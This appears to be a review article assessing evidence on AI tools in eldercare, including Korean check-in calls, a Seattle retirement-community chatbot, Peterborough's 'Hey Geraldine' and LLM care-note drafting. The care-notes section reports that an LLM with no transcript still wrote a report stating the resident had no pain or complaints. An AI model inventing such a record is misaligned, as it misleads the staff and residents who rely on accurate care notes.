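A missed call can also be useful, because it gives staff a reason to check on someone. But following up every missed call to the 335 people who never answered would give staff about 4,000 reports in three months. They would learn little from most of them, since a person who has never answered gives no sign of trouble by missing another call. Municipalities need a different arrangement for these people, such as a home visit, and could identify them within the first month.

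Some people also answer the calls but say little. Khor and Choi (2026), in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, analysed the calls of 2,727 people in Jeongeup, using measures such as silence, vocabulary and emotional tone, and sorted the users into six types. The most talkative type made up 16 percent, while 9 percent rarely responded. Another 24 percent answered reliably but spoke little. A call to someone in this group confirms that the person is alive and able to answer the phone, but it gives an operator little of the fuller picture that the Seoul operators valued.

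The two analyses seem to conflict on smartphone ownership. Choi and colleagues found that smartphone owners answered fewer calls, while Khor and Choi found that more engaged users were more likely to own a smartphone. Both could be true if smartphone owners miss more calls because they are out more often, but talk more readily when they answer. A municipality that measured only answered calls would then underestimate how much these people get from the service.

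### Whether the calls help

The strongest claims of benefit come from Naver, which supplies CareCall. Its report, prepared by researchers at Yonsei University, estimates the service's social value at 14.4 billion won (roughly $10 million) for the institutions that answered a survey. More than three-quarters of this comes from preventing suicides and solitary deaths. The researchers calculated this part by multiplying the number of times staff said the calls had revealed such a risk by the cost of a death, mostly in lost future earnings. This wrongly assumes that every person at risk would have died without the call.

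Savings in staff time on the phone make up only 0.1 percent of the total, or about 870 hours across all the institutions surveyed at the hourly wage in the report. A municipality could check this figure against its own timesheets.

The report also compares 43 districts that adopted CareCall with 43 similar districts that did not. After adoption, emergency visits by people aged 60 and over were 9.2 percent lower than expected based on the comparison districts. The calls are very unlikely to have caused a drop that large. CareCall had about 6,000 users in October 2022, and the data end in 2023. Even if all 6,000 had lived in these 43 districts, there would have been about 140 users per district, and a district typically has tens of thousands of older residents. Preventing every emergency visit by 140 people, or by several times as many, would barely change the total.

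The researchers account for the small number of users when they convert the percentage into 48 fewer emergency patients a year. But if something other than the calls explains most of the 9.2 percent, it could also explain the 48. The report's most striking result, a 44.2 percent smaller rise in solitary deaths, comes from comparing just two provinces with two others, and the researchers warn that outside factors can affect deaths.

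Kang and colleagues, some of whom worked for Naver, tested CareCall on 80 people with dementia who lived at home in Seoul. After 63 calls over 31 weeks, the median score on a 15-point depression scale had fallen from 8.5 to 6.0, and the median memory score had risen from 3 to 4 out of 10. The study had no control group. People who feel especially low at the start of a study often feel better later without any treatment, and people tend to do better on a memory test the second time. Nurses also visited the participants at home to give the tests, and their company may have improved the participants' mood.

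A rural study of SK Telecom's service has the same weakness but also covered families. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025) gave 100 people in Pyeongchang a smart speaker and five automated calls over six months. The main measure, the burden on the relatives who cared for them, fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 88, a change that could be due to chance. A score of up to 20 means little or no burden, so these relatives had little room to improve. The result doesn't rule out a benefit for families under more strain.

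Relatives felt less alone in providing support at the end of the study, but this was only one of 22 questions on the scale. If nothing had changed and the questions were independent, there would still be about a 6 percent chance of at least one result this strong. The older people's depression and anxiety scores also improved, again without a control group. The speaker's emergency function went off three times, all false alarms.

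Reviews of the wider research suggest a small effect on depression and are inconclusive about loneliness. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots. It found mild to moderate improvements in loneliness and depression. However, there were too few good controlled studies, so it had to compare people's scores before and after use, and its figures include any improvement that would have happened anyway.

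*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials, which compare people who receive a tool with similar people who do not. The eight trials had 611 participants in all. Depression scores were 0.25 standard deviations lower among people who received the tools (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.48). Given the spread of scores in the study by Kang's team, that would be about 1.2 points on the 15-point scale, or half the drop that Kang's team found without a control group.

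Even this modest result may not apply to check-up calls. Most of the trials tested robots or cognitive training, and none tested a service that phones people to ask how they are. The benefit was clearest for cognitive training. Tools meant mainly as company, which are more like CareCall, had an estimated effect near zero, with an interval wide enough to include a useful benefit or some harm. Only three trials, with 190 people in total, covered loneliness. Their combined estimate favoured the tools but was so uncertain that Gou and colleagues could not tell whether there was any effect. This evidence is too weak to show whether check-up calls relieve loneliness.

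A trial at Seoul National University should provide much better evidence, though for SK Telecom's service, not CareCall. According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (2025), the researchers enrolled 400 people aged 65 or older through four welfare centres. They randomly assigned them to receive either usual care alone or usual care plus two LLM calls a week for 12 weeks. The main outcome is loneliness. The trial was due to end in March 2026. The registry entry gives no results, but the researchers plan to publish them by March 2027.

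The trial also includes the part-time care workers who look after these older people. The researchers ask them about workload, stress, burnout and their view of AI before and after the 12 weeks. Few studies of chatbots for older people collect this information, although the Seoul pilot of CareCall suggests that the calls can create a lot of work for staff. The registry entry describes random assignment of the older people but not of the workers, so a worker may have some clients who receive calls and some who do not. That would make it hard to tell whether the calls changed the worker's workload.

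Loneliness is easier to compare between the two groups, but the older people will know whether a chatbot has been phoning them, which may affect how they answer. The trial also can't separate the effect of the LLM from that of any regular phone call, because no group receives extra calls from a person. Both groups keep their home visits and calls from care staff, so good results would support adding AI calls to that care. A municipality that wanted to replace some visits with AI calls would need a different trial, in which some people have fewer visits and researchers check whether they are worse off.

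## A retirement community that taught residents how its chatbot works

Unlike CareCall's users, who only have to answer the phone, residents of a large retirement community in Seattle had to navigate an internal website to see the dinner menu or the week's events. A survey there found that only 0 to 12 percent of residents actively used the technologies available to them, although 85 percent wanted to learn more. A team at the University of Washington built an LLM chatbot to make information easier to find, and in 2026 reported on a workshop that taught residents how it works. The workshop is relevant to the common claim in sociotechnical models that training affects whether people use a tool well.

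### From interviews to a working chatbot

People can move into a continuing care retirement community while they are still independent and stay as they need more care. In *Improve Technology and eHealth Literacy in a Retirement Community*, Chung, Chen and colleagues (2024) intended the chatbot to help residents find local information and to teach them about technology and online health information.

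Li, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning from Elders* how the team began by interviewing a member of the community's board and a resident who championed technology. Common difficulties included clicking through menus, checking what the dining hall was serving and adding events to a personal calendar. The team then invented three typical residents, one of whom had poor eyesight and needed larger text, and wrote 20 short descriptions of what such people might want to do. The two interviewees could probably identify a website's faults, but they couldn't easily speak for neighbours who avoid computers.

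Li and colleagues also drew on a later framework by Singh and Sittig. They concluded from it that success would depend on training, support and trust as well as on the software, so they planned introductory workshops and continuing help for users. This is a rare case of researchers using a sociotechnical framework to plan a chatbot rather than to explain its results afterward. The framework's contribution was modest, though, because it did not specify what to teach or for how long, and a team without the framework might also have held a workshop.

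In the pilot, two residents used a customised version of ChatGPT to find the day's menu and add an event to a calendar while thinking aloud. Both succeeded and were highly satisfied. They asked for larger type, stronger contrast, voice input and clearer privacy notices. The next version had adjustable type and a list of topics to click on, so residents had less to type. If someone described severe symptoms, the chatbot advised them to seek help and displayed emergency contacts. It did not give medical advice. For example, a resident who asked whether she could eat an egg despite high blood pressure would get a warning and a suggestion to consult a dietitian.

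The team later compared four LLMs and chose GPT-4.1 because its answers were clearer and more complete (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *User-Centered LLM Chatbot to Bridge Information Gaps in Retirement Community*). Residents who tried the chatbot at this stage found it friendly but wanted links to its sources.

For the workshop, the team restricted the chatbot's answers to the community's event calendar. This gives the chatbot less room to invent events and leaves staff with only one set of data to keep current, whereas ChatAI needed documents from every department. The team also let residents speak their questions and hear the replies. The software added the current date to the prompt, the text it sends to the LLM with each question. Without the date, an LLM can't reliably tell which events are "tomorrow".

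### What residents reported after the workshop

The workshop lasted 90 minutes, including 30 on what LLMs can and cannot do. Of the 35 residents who attended, 25 completed the survey. This is a large group for the field. Johnson, Duin and colleagues (2026), in *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models*, searched for studies up to May 2025 on LLM chatbots in the care of older people and found nine, with 8 to 28 participants each. None tested whether a chatbot was effective in full operation.

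Residents' ratings of how well they understood the chatbot's answers rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its transparency, or how clearly they could see how it works, rose by 0.87 points. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.001), but general trust in the chatbot did not rise significantly (p = 0.11).

Residents rated their own understanding, so the gains are less impressive than the p-values suggest. People tend to feel that they understand something when they have just heard a clear explanation of it. A control group that spent 90 minutes using the chatbot without the lesson would have shown how much of the gain came from the teaching. Another project, *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), used a chatbot called Litti to teach older adults about generative AI. Their knowledge of AI, trust and sense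 of safety did not improve significantly. A live workshop may teach better than a chatbot, but the difference could also come from how the two projects measured learning.

The Washington residents were also highly educated, and nearly all used the internet daily. The team acknowledges that the ten who skipped the survey may have been the most anxious about AI. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers, most of them on technology older than LLMs, and found that most studies had recruited mainly women and highly educated people. A care home whose residents have little experience with computers would probably see smaller gains from the same 30 minutes, or need to allow more time.

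### Whether unchanged trust is a good result

Trust did not rise after the workshop. The Washington team saw this as a sign of calibrated trust, meaning that residents had begun to match their trust to the chatbot's actual performance. Trust can become better calibrated without rising overall, because a general rating combines very different tasks. Suppose a resident rates her trust at 3 out of 5 for every task before the workshop. Afterwards she gives the chatbot 4 for event times, having learned that it uses the calendar, and 2 for medical questions, having learned that LLMs can invent facts. Her average is still 3, but she is better prepared to use the chatbot.

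The residents' comments fit this account. They welcomed help with community logistics, rejected AI for medical or financial matters, and wanted evidence they could check. But they may have held these views before the workshop. Deng and colleagues had already heard requests for source links in earlier sessions, so the workshop can't fully explain those requests.

It is also unclear whether trust stayed the same. If residents' trust ratings varied about as much as their other two ratings, a p-value of 0.11 would mean a change of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, about half the size of the other gains. Trust may therefore have risen by a worthwhile amount, but 25 people were too few to confirm it.

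Steady trust isn't always good either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong, but greater trust helped when it was right. If the Washington chatbot nearly always reads the calendar correctly, residents who remain wary will waste time checking its answers, and ideally their trust would have risen for that one task.

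The residents' request for sources is sensible in either case. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people rely more on correct LLM answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations of why an answer was correct increased reliance on both. Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults* reports that older people are unlikely to trust a voice assistant that doesn't explain its suggestions, but explanations may also make them trust wrong ones. A link to the calendar entry would be more useful to the Seattle residents than an explanation, because it lets them check the time themselves.

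### Does teaching change what people do?

The Washington team measured residents' attitudes but did not test whether they caught errors. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether 36 Estonian high-school students caught ChatGPT's errors. The students were randomly assigned to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. They then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

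Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. They accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19.1 percent. Overall, they made the appropriate choice 57 percent of the time, and the other group did so about 62 percent of the time. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. If the same thing happened in Seattle, a survey of understanding and trust would not have detected it.

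Longer teaching with practice has had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained how LLMs fail, and pupils practised judging and improving questions and answers. Two days later, all the pupils used an LLM to solve science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, but half the questions left out important details. After using an incomplete question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The workshop pupils' final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

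Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes and skills predicted neither how they used the LLM nor how well they scored. This weakens the case for judging AI courses, including the Seattle one, by questionnaire. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The study also can't show whether practice made the difference, because the French workshop was much longer than the roughly four minutes the Estonian students spent reading.

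Older people seem to want practice. Tang, Song and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 people aged 50 and over for *AI Literacy Education for Older Adults*, and 59 percent chose hands-on activities over theory, observation or a structured class. Many said they didn't know where to start. However, the researchers recruited by email and ran the survey online, so they missed people who can't use email or online surveys.

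Teaching can also change which questions people intend to ask. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had no university education. Those who watched a short animation about ChatGPT were less willing than the control group to ask it risky health questions, such as what a blood test result meant (an average intention of 2.42 out of 5, compared with 3.12). They were just as willing to ask safer questions, such as what a blood test measures. Their general trust was also lower, at 2.58 compared with 3.17 in the control group.

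This is better evidence of calibration than a single trust score, because people became more cautious only where caution made sense. It also suggests that such teaching can work for people with less education than the Seattle residents. But the study measured intentions, and someone worried about a test result at midnight may ask ChatGPT despite intending not to.

The retirement community could test behaviour cheaply and without risk to anyone's health. The team could show residents ten answers about events, three with the wrong time or room, and put the printed calendar on the table. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would judge the answers before the workshop and half after it. If the workshop works, the second group should reject more of the three wrong answers without rejecting more of the seven correct ones. The team could repeat the test three months later to see whether the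 lesson lasted, and check the chatbot's logs to see who was still using it. The single session in 2026 provides no evidence on either point, or on the continuing support Li and colleagues had planned.

### Reaching people who don't come to a workshop

Courses for older people are spreading beyond research projects. Star Tribune's *How seniors are confronting the dizzying world of AI* describes a ten-week course at a Maryland senior centre, where students try to tell AI-generated images from real ones. But many communities can't provide a teacher, and the least confident residents may not attend a course. The Washington team considered building a tutorial into the chatbot, but worried that a long one would make people give up before they asked a question.

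A few words beside each answer might be a lighter alternative. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed screenshots of chatbot answers to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over. Half of the participants also saw source labels and a reminder that the answer might be incomplete. This group reported a slightly stronger intention to check the information (4.72 compared with 4.41 on a seven-point scale) and rated the answers as slightly less trustworthy. In this group, 42 percent opened a panel of source information when offered it, compared with 27 percent of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and did not identify real documents. A retirement community should link to the actual calendar entry, because a vague label could reassure residents without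 giving them anything to check.

### What training could not fix

Residents gave the chatbot an average of 60.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which researchers commonly treat about 68 as average. The two residents in the pilot had been much more enthusiastic, but a test with two people can reveal little about a whole community. Older residents tended to give lower scores (r = −0.50). Age accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, though with so few people the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The cause may be eyesight, steadiness of hand or experience with computers, which often change with age, rather than age itself.

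Voice input spared residents from typing, but they still had to scroll through long answers, double-click and hit small buttons. A resident with a tremor may be unable to double-click even if they understand how an LLM works. In the eight-dimension model, these are faults in the human-computer interface, and another half-hour of teaching would at best help residents work around them. It would be better to require only one click, enlarge the buttons and have the chatbot list the next three events instead of the whole week's.

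The team suggests letting residents aged 80 and over navigate entirely by voice. This would suit people who can't control a mouse, but a resident with hearing loss would still need large text on the screen, and few people can remember a dozen events after hearing them once. A community that wants to include its oldest residents should offer both voice navigation and large text, and test them with people over 80 before spending money on workshops.

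## AI assistants for care workers

A resident who can't manage a chatbot's small buttons will often ask a care worker for help. Employers are also giving care staff their own AI assistants, usually hoping to save time. These tools save time only if they remove more work than they add, and employers tend to leave the added work out of the figures they publish.

### Hey Geraldine

Geraldine Jinks had worked for Peterborough City Council in England for 35 years when the council turned her knowledge into a chatbot. She is a therapy practitioner who advises colleagues on technology-enabled care, such as sensors and alarms that help people live safely at home. According to Public Sector Executive's *Council turns long-standing staff member into a Chatbot to support social workers*, she received so many questions, often the same simple ones, that she struggled to finish her own work, and colleagues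 had to manage without her when she was on leave. In 2023 the council hired two firms to help, with money from a government fund for getting people out of hospital sooner.

In an example from BBC News' *Council turns experienced worker into AI chatbot*, a social worker asks the chatbot, Hey Geraldine, what could help a client who forgets to turn the oven off. It suggests several options, such as a locking cooker valve or a visit from the fire service, and links to further information. The council had considered commercial systems, but Apolitical's *Hey Geraldine* reports that these raised concerns about data privacy and did not reflect local circumstances.

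Jinks spent three months working with the developers on the content and wrote the answers in her own chatty style. Hornsby (2025), the council's head of service improvement, reports in *Peterborough City Council’s digital transformation journey* that the chatbot now draws on more than 500 pages of information. It runs on the My AskAI platform, according to Health Tech World's *Council transforms employee expertise into AI chatbot* (2025). The council therefore depends on an outside firm for the software and on its own staff for the content.

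Some colleagues told Jinks they had thought they were chatting with her. HR Grapevine's *'Hey Geraldine' is charming, but should we be this comfortable cloning colleagues?* (2025) says that copying a colleague could be unsettling, but accepts that Jinks seems happy with it. Colleagues have good reason to trust Jinks, who can ask about the client before she answers and can admit when she isn't sure. They may trust a program with her name and manner just as much before they know how often it is wrong. A clear label and an easy way to pass unusual cases to the real Jinks would help.

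The council claims that the chatbot saved over 300 hours in a six-week trial. It reached this figure by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed saving for each one:

1,200 conversations × 15 minutes = 300 hours

The conversations are easy to count, but the council's account gives no source for the figure of 15 minutes saved per conversation. The trial averaged 40 conversations per working day. At 15 minutes each, these would have taken Jinks ten hours a day, more than she could have worked. Other therapists may have answered some of these questions before the trial, but staff probably also asked the chatbot things they would never have bothered a colleague with. Those answers may have improved someone's care without saving anybody 15 minutes. If half the conversations replaced a ten-minute question to a colleague, the chatbot saved 100 hours, minus the time Jinks spent on the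 content.

Jinks's own experience is better evidence that the tool helps. She reports fewer interruptions and says she finishes her work more quickly. The council could have measured the change in interruptions by asking her to record every question from colleagues for two weeks before the launch and again for two weeks six months later.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation since the trial. Hornsby treats the take-up of the council's digital tools as proof of their success with staff. She also reports 41 percent more planned reviews of people's care and 33 percent fewer unplanned reviews in a crisis. These figures cover a programme that also includes automated paperwork and software that predicts who may need help, so they don't measure Hey Geraldine's own contribution.

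Some staff initially feared that AI would replace skilled practitioners. This was understandable because the council's leader, Jones (2025), presented the chatbot in a column as part of an effort to reduce costs, and noted that social care takes 77 pence of every pound the council receives in local taxes. The council responded to the fear by involving its principal social worker and recruiting "digital champions" from every team to promote the tools and report problems.

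Neither Hornsby nor Public Sector Executive says who keeps the content current, a job that hospital departments neglected with ChatAI. Jinks is the obvious candidate, but the council would then still depend on one person, which is the problem it set out to solve. If she retired and nobody took over, the chatbot would go on recommending devices that the council no longer supplied. Checking 500 pages at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, so even two full reviews a year would take much less time than the council believes it saves.

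The council also planned a version for residents. The Local Government Association's *OSCAR* now lists Hey Geraldine among the chatbots available to residents, and describes a system, still at the proof-of-concept stage, that would direct each question to the right chatbot. A trial with staff provides little evidence about whether residents can use the chatbot safely, because they are less able to catch a bad answer. A social worker who reads about locking valves knows the client and may realise that his forgetfulness is new and that he should see a doctor, whereas his worried daughter might just buy the valve. Hornsby's policy is that digital tools should add to other ways of contacting the council, and the daughter would be safer if she could easily reach a person.

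### Turning conversations into care notes

Peterborough's social care staff also use Magic Notes, which automates note-taking and report writing. Hornsby reports that it saves each practitioner four to six hours a week and that over 90 percent of staff want to keep it. Notes are harder to automate in a care home, where the important facts come up in small talk while a care worker helps someone wash or dress. In *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) describe an LLM assistant for this work that they deployed in one residential home for 22 weeks.

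A care worker wears a small recorder while she looks after a resident. Afterwards she uploads the recording at a touchscreen and selects the resident's name. One program turns the speech into text, and another labels each line with its speaker. An LLM then writes a seven-point summary, following the researchers' instructions about what is relevant to care. The worker receives the draft as a Word file, corrects it and transfers it to the home's record system. She can also dictate a summary after the visit instead of recording it.

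The least reliable step was identifying the speaker. The recorder was on the care worker's clothing, so it picked up her voice clearly, but residents spoke more softly and there was background noise. The LLM therefore attributed some of the workers' remarks to residents. If a care worker mentioned that her back had kept her awake, for example, the draft might record that the resident slept badly because of back pain, and a nurse could change the resident's medication as a result. In eight drafts that Kletter and Koeszegi analysed closely, an average of 27 percent of the lines contained information about the care worker, and most of these lines mixed it with information about the resident.

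The researchers tried to correct this by giving the LLM a profile of the worker, so that it could recognise facts about her. Software built the profile from her earlier recordings, and it included her family situation, her pet, her views on the weather and signs of exhaustion from a heavy workload. With the profile, the number of such errors in the eight drafts fell from 15 to 10. This is a modest improvement for a considerable loss of privacy. Some staff already feared that their employer would use the recordings to monitor them, and a file that notes an employee's exhaustion makes that fear more reasonable. *Privacy at the Core*, by the same researchers, proposes a filter for sensitive content. Giving the resident a microphone too might be simpler. Dictation would also avoid the problem because only the worker speaks, but it takes up time after the visit.

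Two care workers rated 17 drafts. They gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 for quality and considered 76 percent of the content usable, but their ratings did not always match how much they edited. One worker rated a draft as 100 percent usable, then made more changes than there were words in her final version. The other rated a draft as 40 percent usable but made about one change for every 11 words, and may have run out of time. A care home therefore can't assume that a lightly edited draft was a good one.

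In the most worrying case, the workstation ran out of memory while processing a recording, so the LLM received no transcript but wrote a report anyway. According to the report, the resident had no complaints, no pain and no change in mood or behaviour. The care worker rated the report 4 out of 5, called 90 percent of it usable and added positive comments.

This looks like over-reliance, but the worker had been with the resident and may have known that nothing was wrong. In that case, the statements were true by luck. The software would have written the same text if the resident had complained of chest pain, and a tired worker might have let it through. Developers can prevent this failure by having the software refuse to write a report without a transcript.

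Other invented or missing details are harder to catch. Many of the care workers were writing in a second language, and their corrected reports often contained spelling and grammar mistakes that weren't in the drafts. Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that people who doubt their own writing may hesitate to change polished text. The researchers propose that the software occasionally ask the worker a question to help her recall details, such as a facial expression that a recorder can't capture. The questions could improve the notes, but staff will probably click past them if they appear too often.

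Staff don't seem to have used the assistant much. Testing and deployment produced 60 transcripts from eight care workers. Even if all 60 came from the 22-week deployment, that would be fewer than three a week for the whole home. Taking part added to the staff's workload, and fear of being monitored may also have discouraged them. These totals don't show whether use rose or fell.

They also can't show whether such a tool saves time once staff are used to it. Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, timed staff in German long-term care before and after they began using a speech assistant, and found that documentation took less time with it. This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, but the study had no comparison group, and its first author works for voize, which sells the assistant.

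### Technical support as care work

Care workers also do extra work when the technology is meant for residents. Wu, Ross and Kim (2026), in *Providing Tech Support as Care Work Among Care Workers*, interviewed 20 workers at assisted living facilities in the New York area. The workers rarely mentioned technology when describing their jobs, but when asked about it directly, all of them reported helping residents with it, mostly with apps on phones and tablets. One medication assistant sometimes had five people calling for him at once.

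Much of the work was repetitive, because residents would soon need a worker to explain the same app step by step again. This limits what lessons for residents can achieve, since someone with memory loss may never learn to use a device alone. Some of the difficulty came from the products. One nurse described a voice assistant that kept misunderstanding Spanish-speaking residents, who then asked the staff for help.

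Besides fixing devices, workers arranged video calls with families and checked whether a relative was happy for a resident to go online. Some facilities told staff to supervise the use of expensive shared equipment. One administrator watched a resident use an automatic pill dispenser because the resident had missed a dose. Staff also had to calm people who panicked when something stopped working, and tactfully offer help to those who didn't want to admit they needed it.

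Like the operators who read CareCall's logs, the workers were doing work that the technology created, and they disagreed about whether it was their job. Some saw it as a natural part of care and enjoyed it, especially when they helped someone reach a relative. Others thought the facility should hire technical staff. "Unrecognised" describes the work better than "unpaid", because most of it probably took place during paid shifts. But if the employer doesn't allow time for it, workers have to take that time from other residents or from their own breaks.

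Wu and colleagues did not measure how long this support took. Managers helped to recruit the participants, so participants may have been reluctant to complain. A facility could estimate the time itself. If it has 60 residents and each needs help twice a week for five minutes, the support takes ten hours of staff time a week, or a quarter of a full-time job. A facility that plans to give its residents a chatbot should add the cost of this time to the price of the software, then check the estimate after a month. Wu and colleagues recommend paid workshops, better pay and a role for care workers in designing the technology. The workshops would help staff who don't know the devices, but they would not give anyone more time.

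### Why adaptation may matter more than adoption

Staff can also change a technology to suit their work. *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (Chang and Wang, 2026) studied two homes for six months as they introduced an AI monitoring system. The system used motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers and microphones to detect falls and alert staff. The first author observed staff at work, and the researchers interviewed 30 care workers.

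The system produced many false alarms at first. One care worker spent two nights adjusting a pressure mat because a resident's Parkinson's tremors kept triggering it. Another put frosted tape over a blinking light because a resident with dementia thought the sensor was broken and tried to unplug it. Staff decorated the fall-alert pendants with beads and charms, and fewer residents abandoned them. Day staff wanted to prevent falls while night staff wanted to protect residents' sleep, so after weeks of argument they agreed on different alarm settings for each shift.

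Chang and Wang conclude that effective integration depends on adaptation rather than adoption, but many models and evaluations, including UTAUT and measures of reach, focus on uptake. Uptake counts are useful when people can choose whether to use a tool. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that after a health system made an LLM search tool available to all eligible staff, 1,768 people began using it in 29 days, compared with 867 in the previous 302 days. The published daily rate implies that about a fifth of eligible staff tried it in that first month.

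Uptake is much less informative when managers install a system and expect everyone to use it, as in the Chinese homes. Staff already counted as users when the monitoring system was producing constant false alarms and they had to check rooms by hand. Some of their later improvements reduced use. For instance, they often suspended the bed-exit alarm for residents who wandered at night and checked on them in person, so a manager who tracked only the number of active alarms would have seen a decline.

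But the fact that staff adapt a system doesn't show that it is succeeding either. Staff lowered the sensitivity of some sensors and muted less urgent alerts during family visits, which could delay help after a fall. One care worker turned off a voice alert because it made a resident uneasy, and worried that someone would notice. She may have been right, but a manager who doesn't know about the change can't check whether it is safe. Homes should let staff adjust such systems, keep a record of each change and review it after any fall.

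The study can't show that adapting the system made it effective, because both homes adapted it and the researchers did not test whether residents were safer as a result. The homes were also national showcases with access to the system's engineers, so staff elsewhere may find it harder to get an alarm changed. A better test would let staff change the settings in some homes, keep the supplier's settings in others, and compare falls, false alarms and staff time.

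Adaptation also created extra work, especially for junior staff, who did much of the manual checking and logging when the system failed. Experienced colleagues were better able to get procedures changed. Two care workers kept up their manual checks even after two weeks of stable operation, because they feared that someone would fall without the alarm going off. This was sensible as long as nobody had shown them how many falls the system missed, but it meant the system was not yet saving them any work.

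AI assistants differ in which parts staff can change. Jinks could rewrite a poor answer in Hey Geraldine. The care workers in Kletter and Koeszegi's study could correct each draft, but only the researchers could change the instructions to the LLM, so the same mistake could return the next day. Kletter and Koeszegi now propose letting workers flag sentences about themselves and edit their own profiles, so that their corrections would also improve later drafts.

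### A controlled study of AI triage in Sweden

None of these deployments had a comparison group, and surveys don't make up for that. Naseer and Dellve (2025), in *Assessing the Use of Welfare Technology in Social Care for Older Adults*, surveyed 1,163 Swedish assistant nurses, about half of whom had received training in care technology. Trained nurses had twice the odds of reporting that technology had improved continuity of care. However, only 23 percent of those invited replied, and, like the survey about electronic records, this one can't isolate the effect of training.

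A study in the Swedish municipality of Gävle does include a comparison. The municipality is introducing the Visiba Triage App in its nursing homes and home care for older people. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs attention. According to the study's registry entry, ISRCTN (2025), a care worker who is concerned about someone answers questions on a work phone, and the AI chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. A nurse then receives a summary with a suggested level of urgency and possible diagnoses. Primary care patients in Sweden already use the software to report their own symptoms, but nobody has used it in eldercare before.

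Two units with 154 care workers and 39 nurses will get the app, with training and support. The researchers will compare them with two similar units without the app, which have 161 care workers and 34 nurses. They will survey staff before the app is introduced and again after six and 12 months. The main outcome is the work environment, including workload, teamwork and support for staff. They will also look at burnout, sick leave, staff turnover, reported errors and the time spent on calls between care workers and nurses.

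The researchers have posted no results. They plan to recruit participants until the end of 2027 and complete the study a year later.

The study should provide much better information on workload than the 300 hours in Peterborough, because it will cover the app's effects on both care workers and nurses. If the app shortens calls for nurses, care workers may have to type more. Staff will also take a knowledge test before the app is introduced and again a year later. The results could show whether the app's questions teach care workers what to look for, or whether they learn less because they rely on the app instead of thinking for themselves.

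But the municipality did not assign the units at random, and each group has only two. If one unit gets an excellent new manager during the year, the resulting improvement could look like an effect of the app. The comparison also can't separate the app's effect from that of the training and support, since the same two units receive all three. To find out whether the training mattered, the municipality would need another group of units with the app and only basic instructions.

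The planned measures of quality and safety are also weaker than those of workload. Staff will rate the safety climate in their unit and their satisfaction with the care they give. The researchers will also collect error reports, but these could increase either because staff make more errors or because they are more willing to report them. None of these measures directly tests whether the app judges urgency correctly. The municipality could check this by asking an experienced nurse to assess a sample of cases without seeing the app's suggestions. Comparing those assessments with the app's suggestions and the original decisions would show how often the app was wrong and how often the nurse on duty followed it.

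## Trials of AI assistance with and without staff training

The Gävle study will not show how much training contributes. Several randomised trials with doctors bear on this question, and some of the researchers who ran them have concluded that training is essential. But these trials randomly assigned access to an AI, errors in its advice or warnings about those errors, and none randomly assigned training.

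### Doctors who used GPT-4 without a course

The best-known trial took place in late 2023, when GPT-4 was less than a year old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

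The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors might do better if they learned to write prompts. This is plausible, since the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote theirs under time pressure. But the doctors may also have seen correct suggestions and dismissed them, which training in prompt writing would not fix. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not test any of these explanations and that its confidence interval includes a modest benefit. Doctors who already used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points from it, and the others gained nothing. The interval for the experienced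 users was −7 to 16, so their gain could easily be due to chance.

The type of task may matter as much as the user's skill. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors recruited through the same three institutions decided how to manage patients, a task that often has no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without it.

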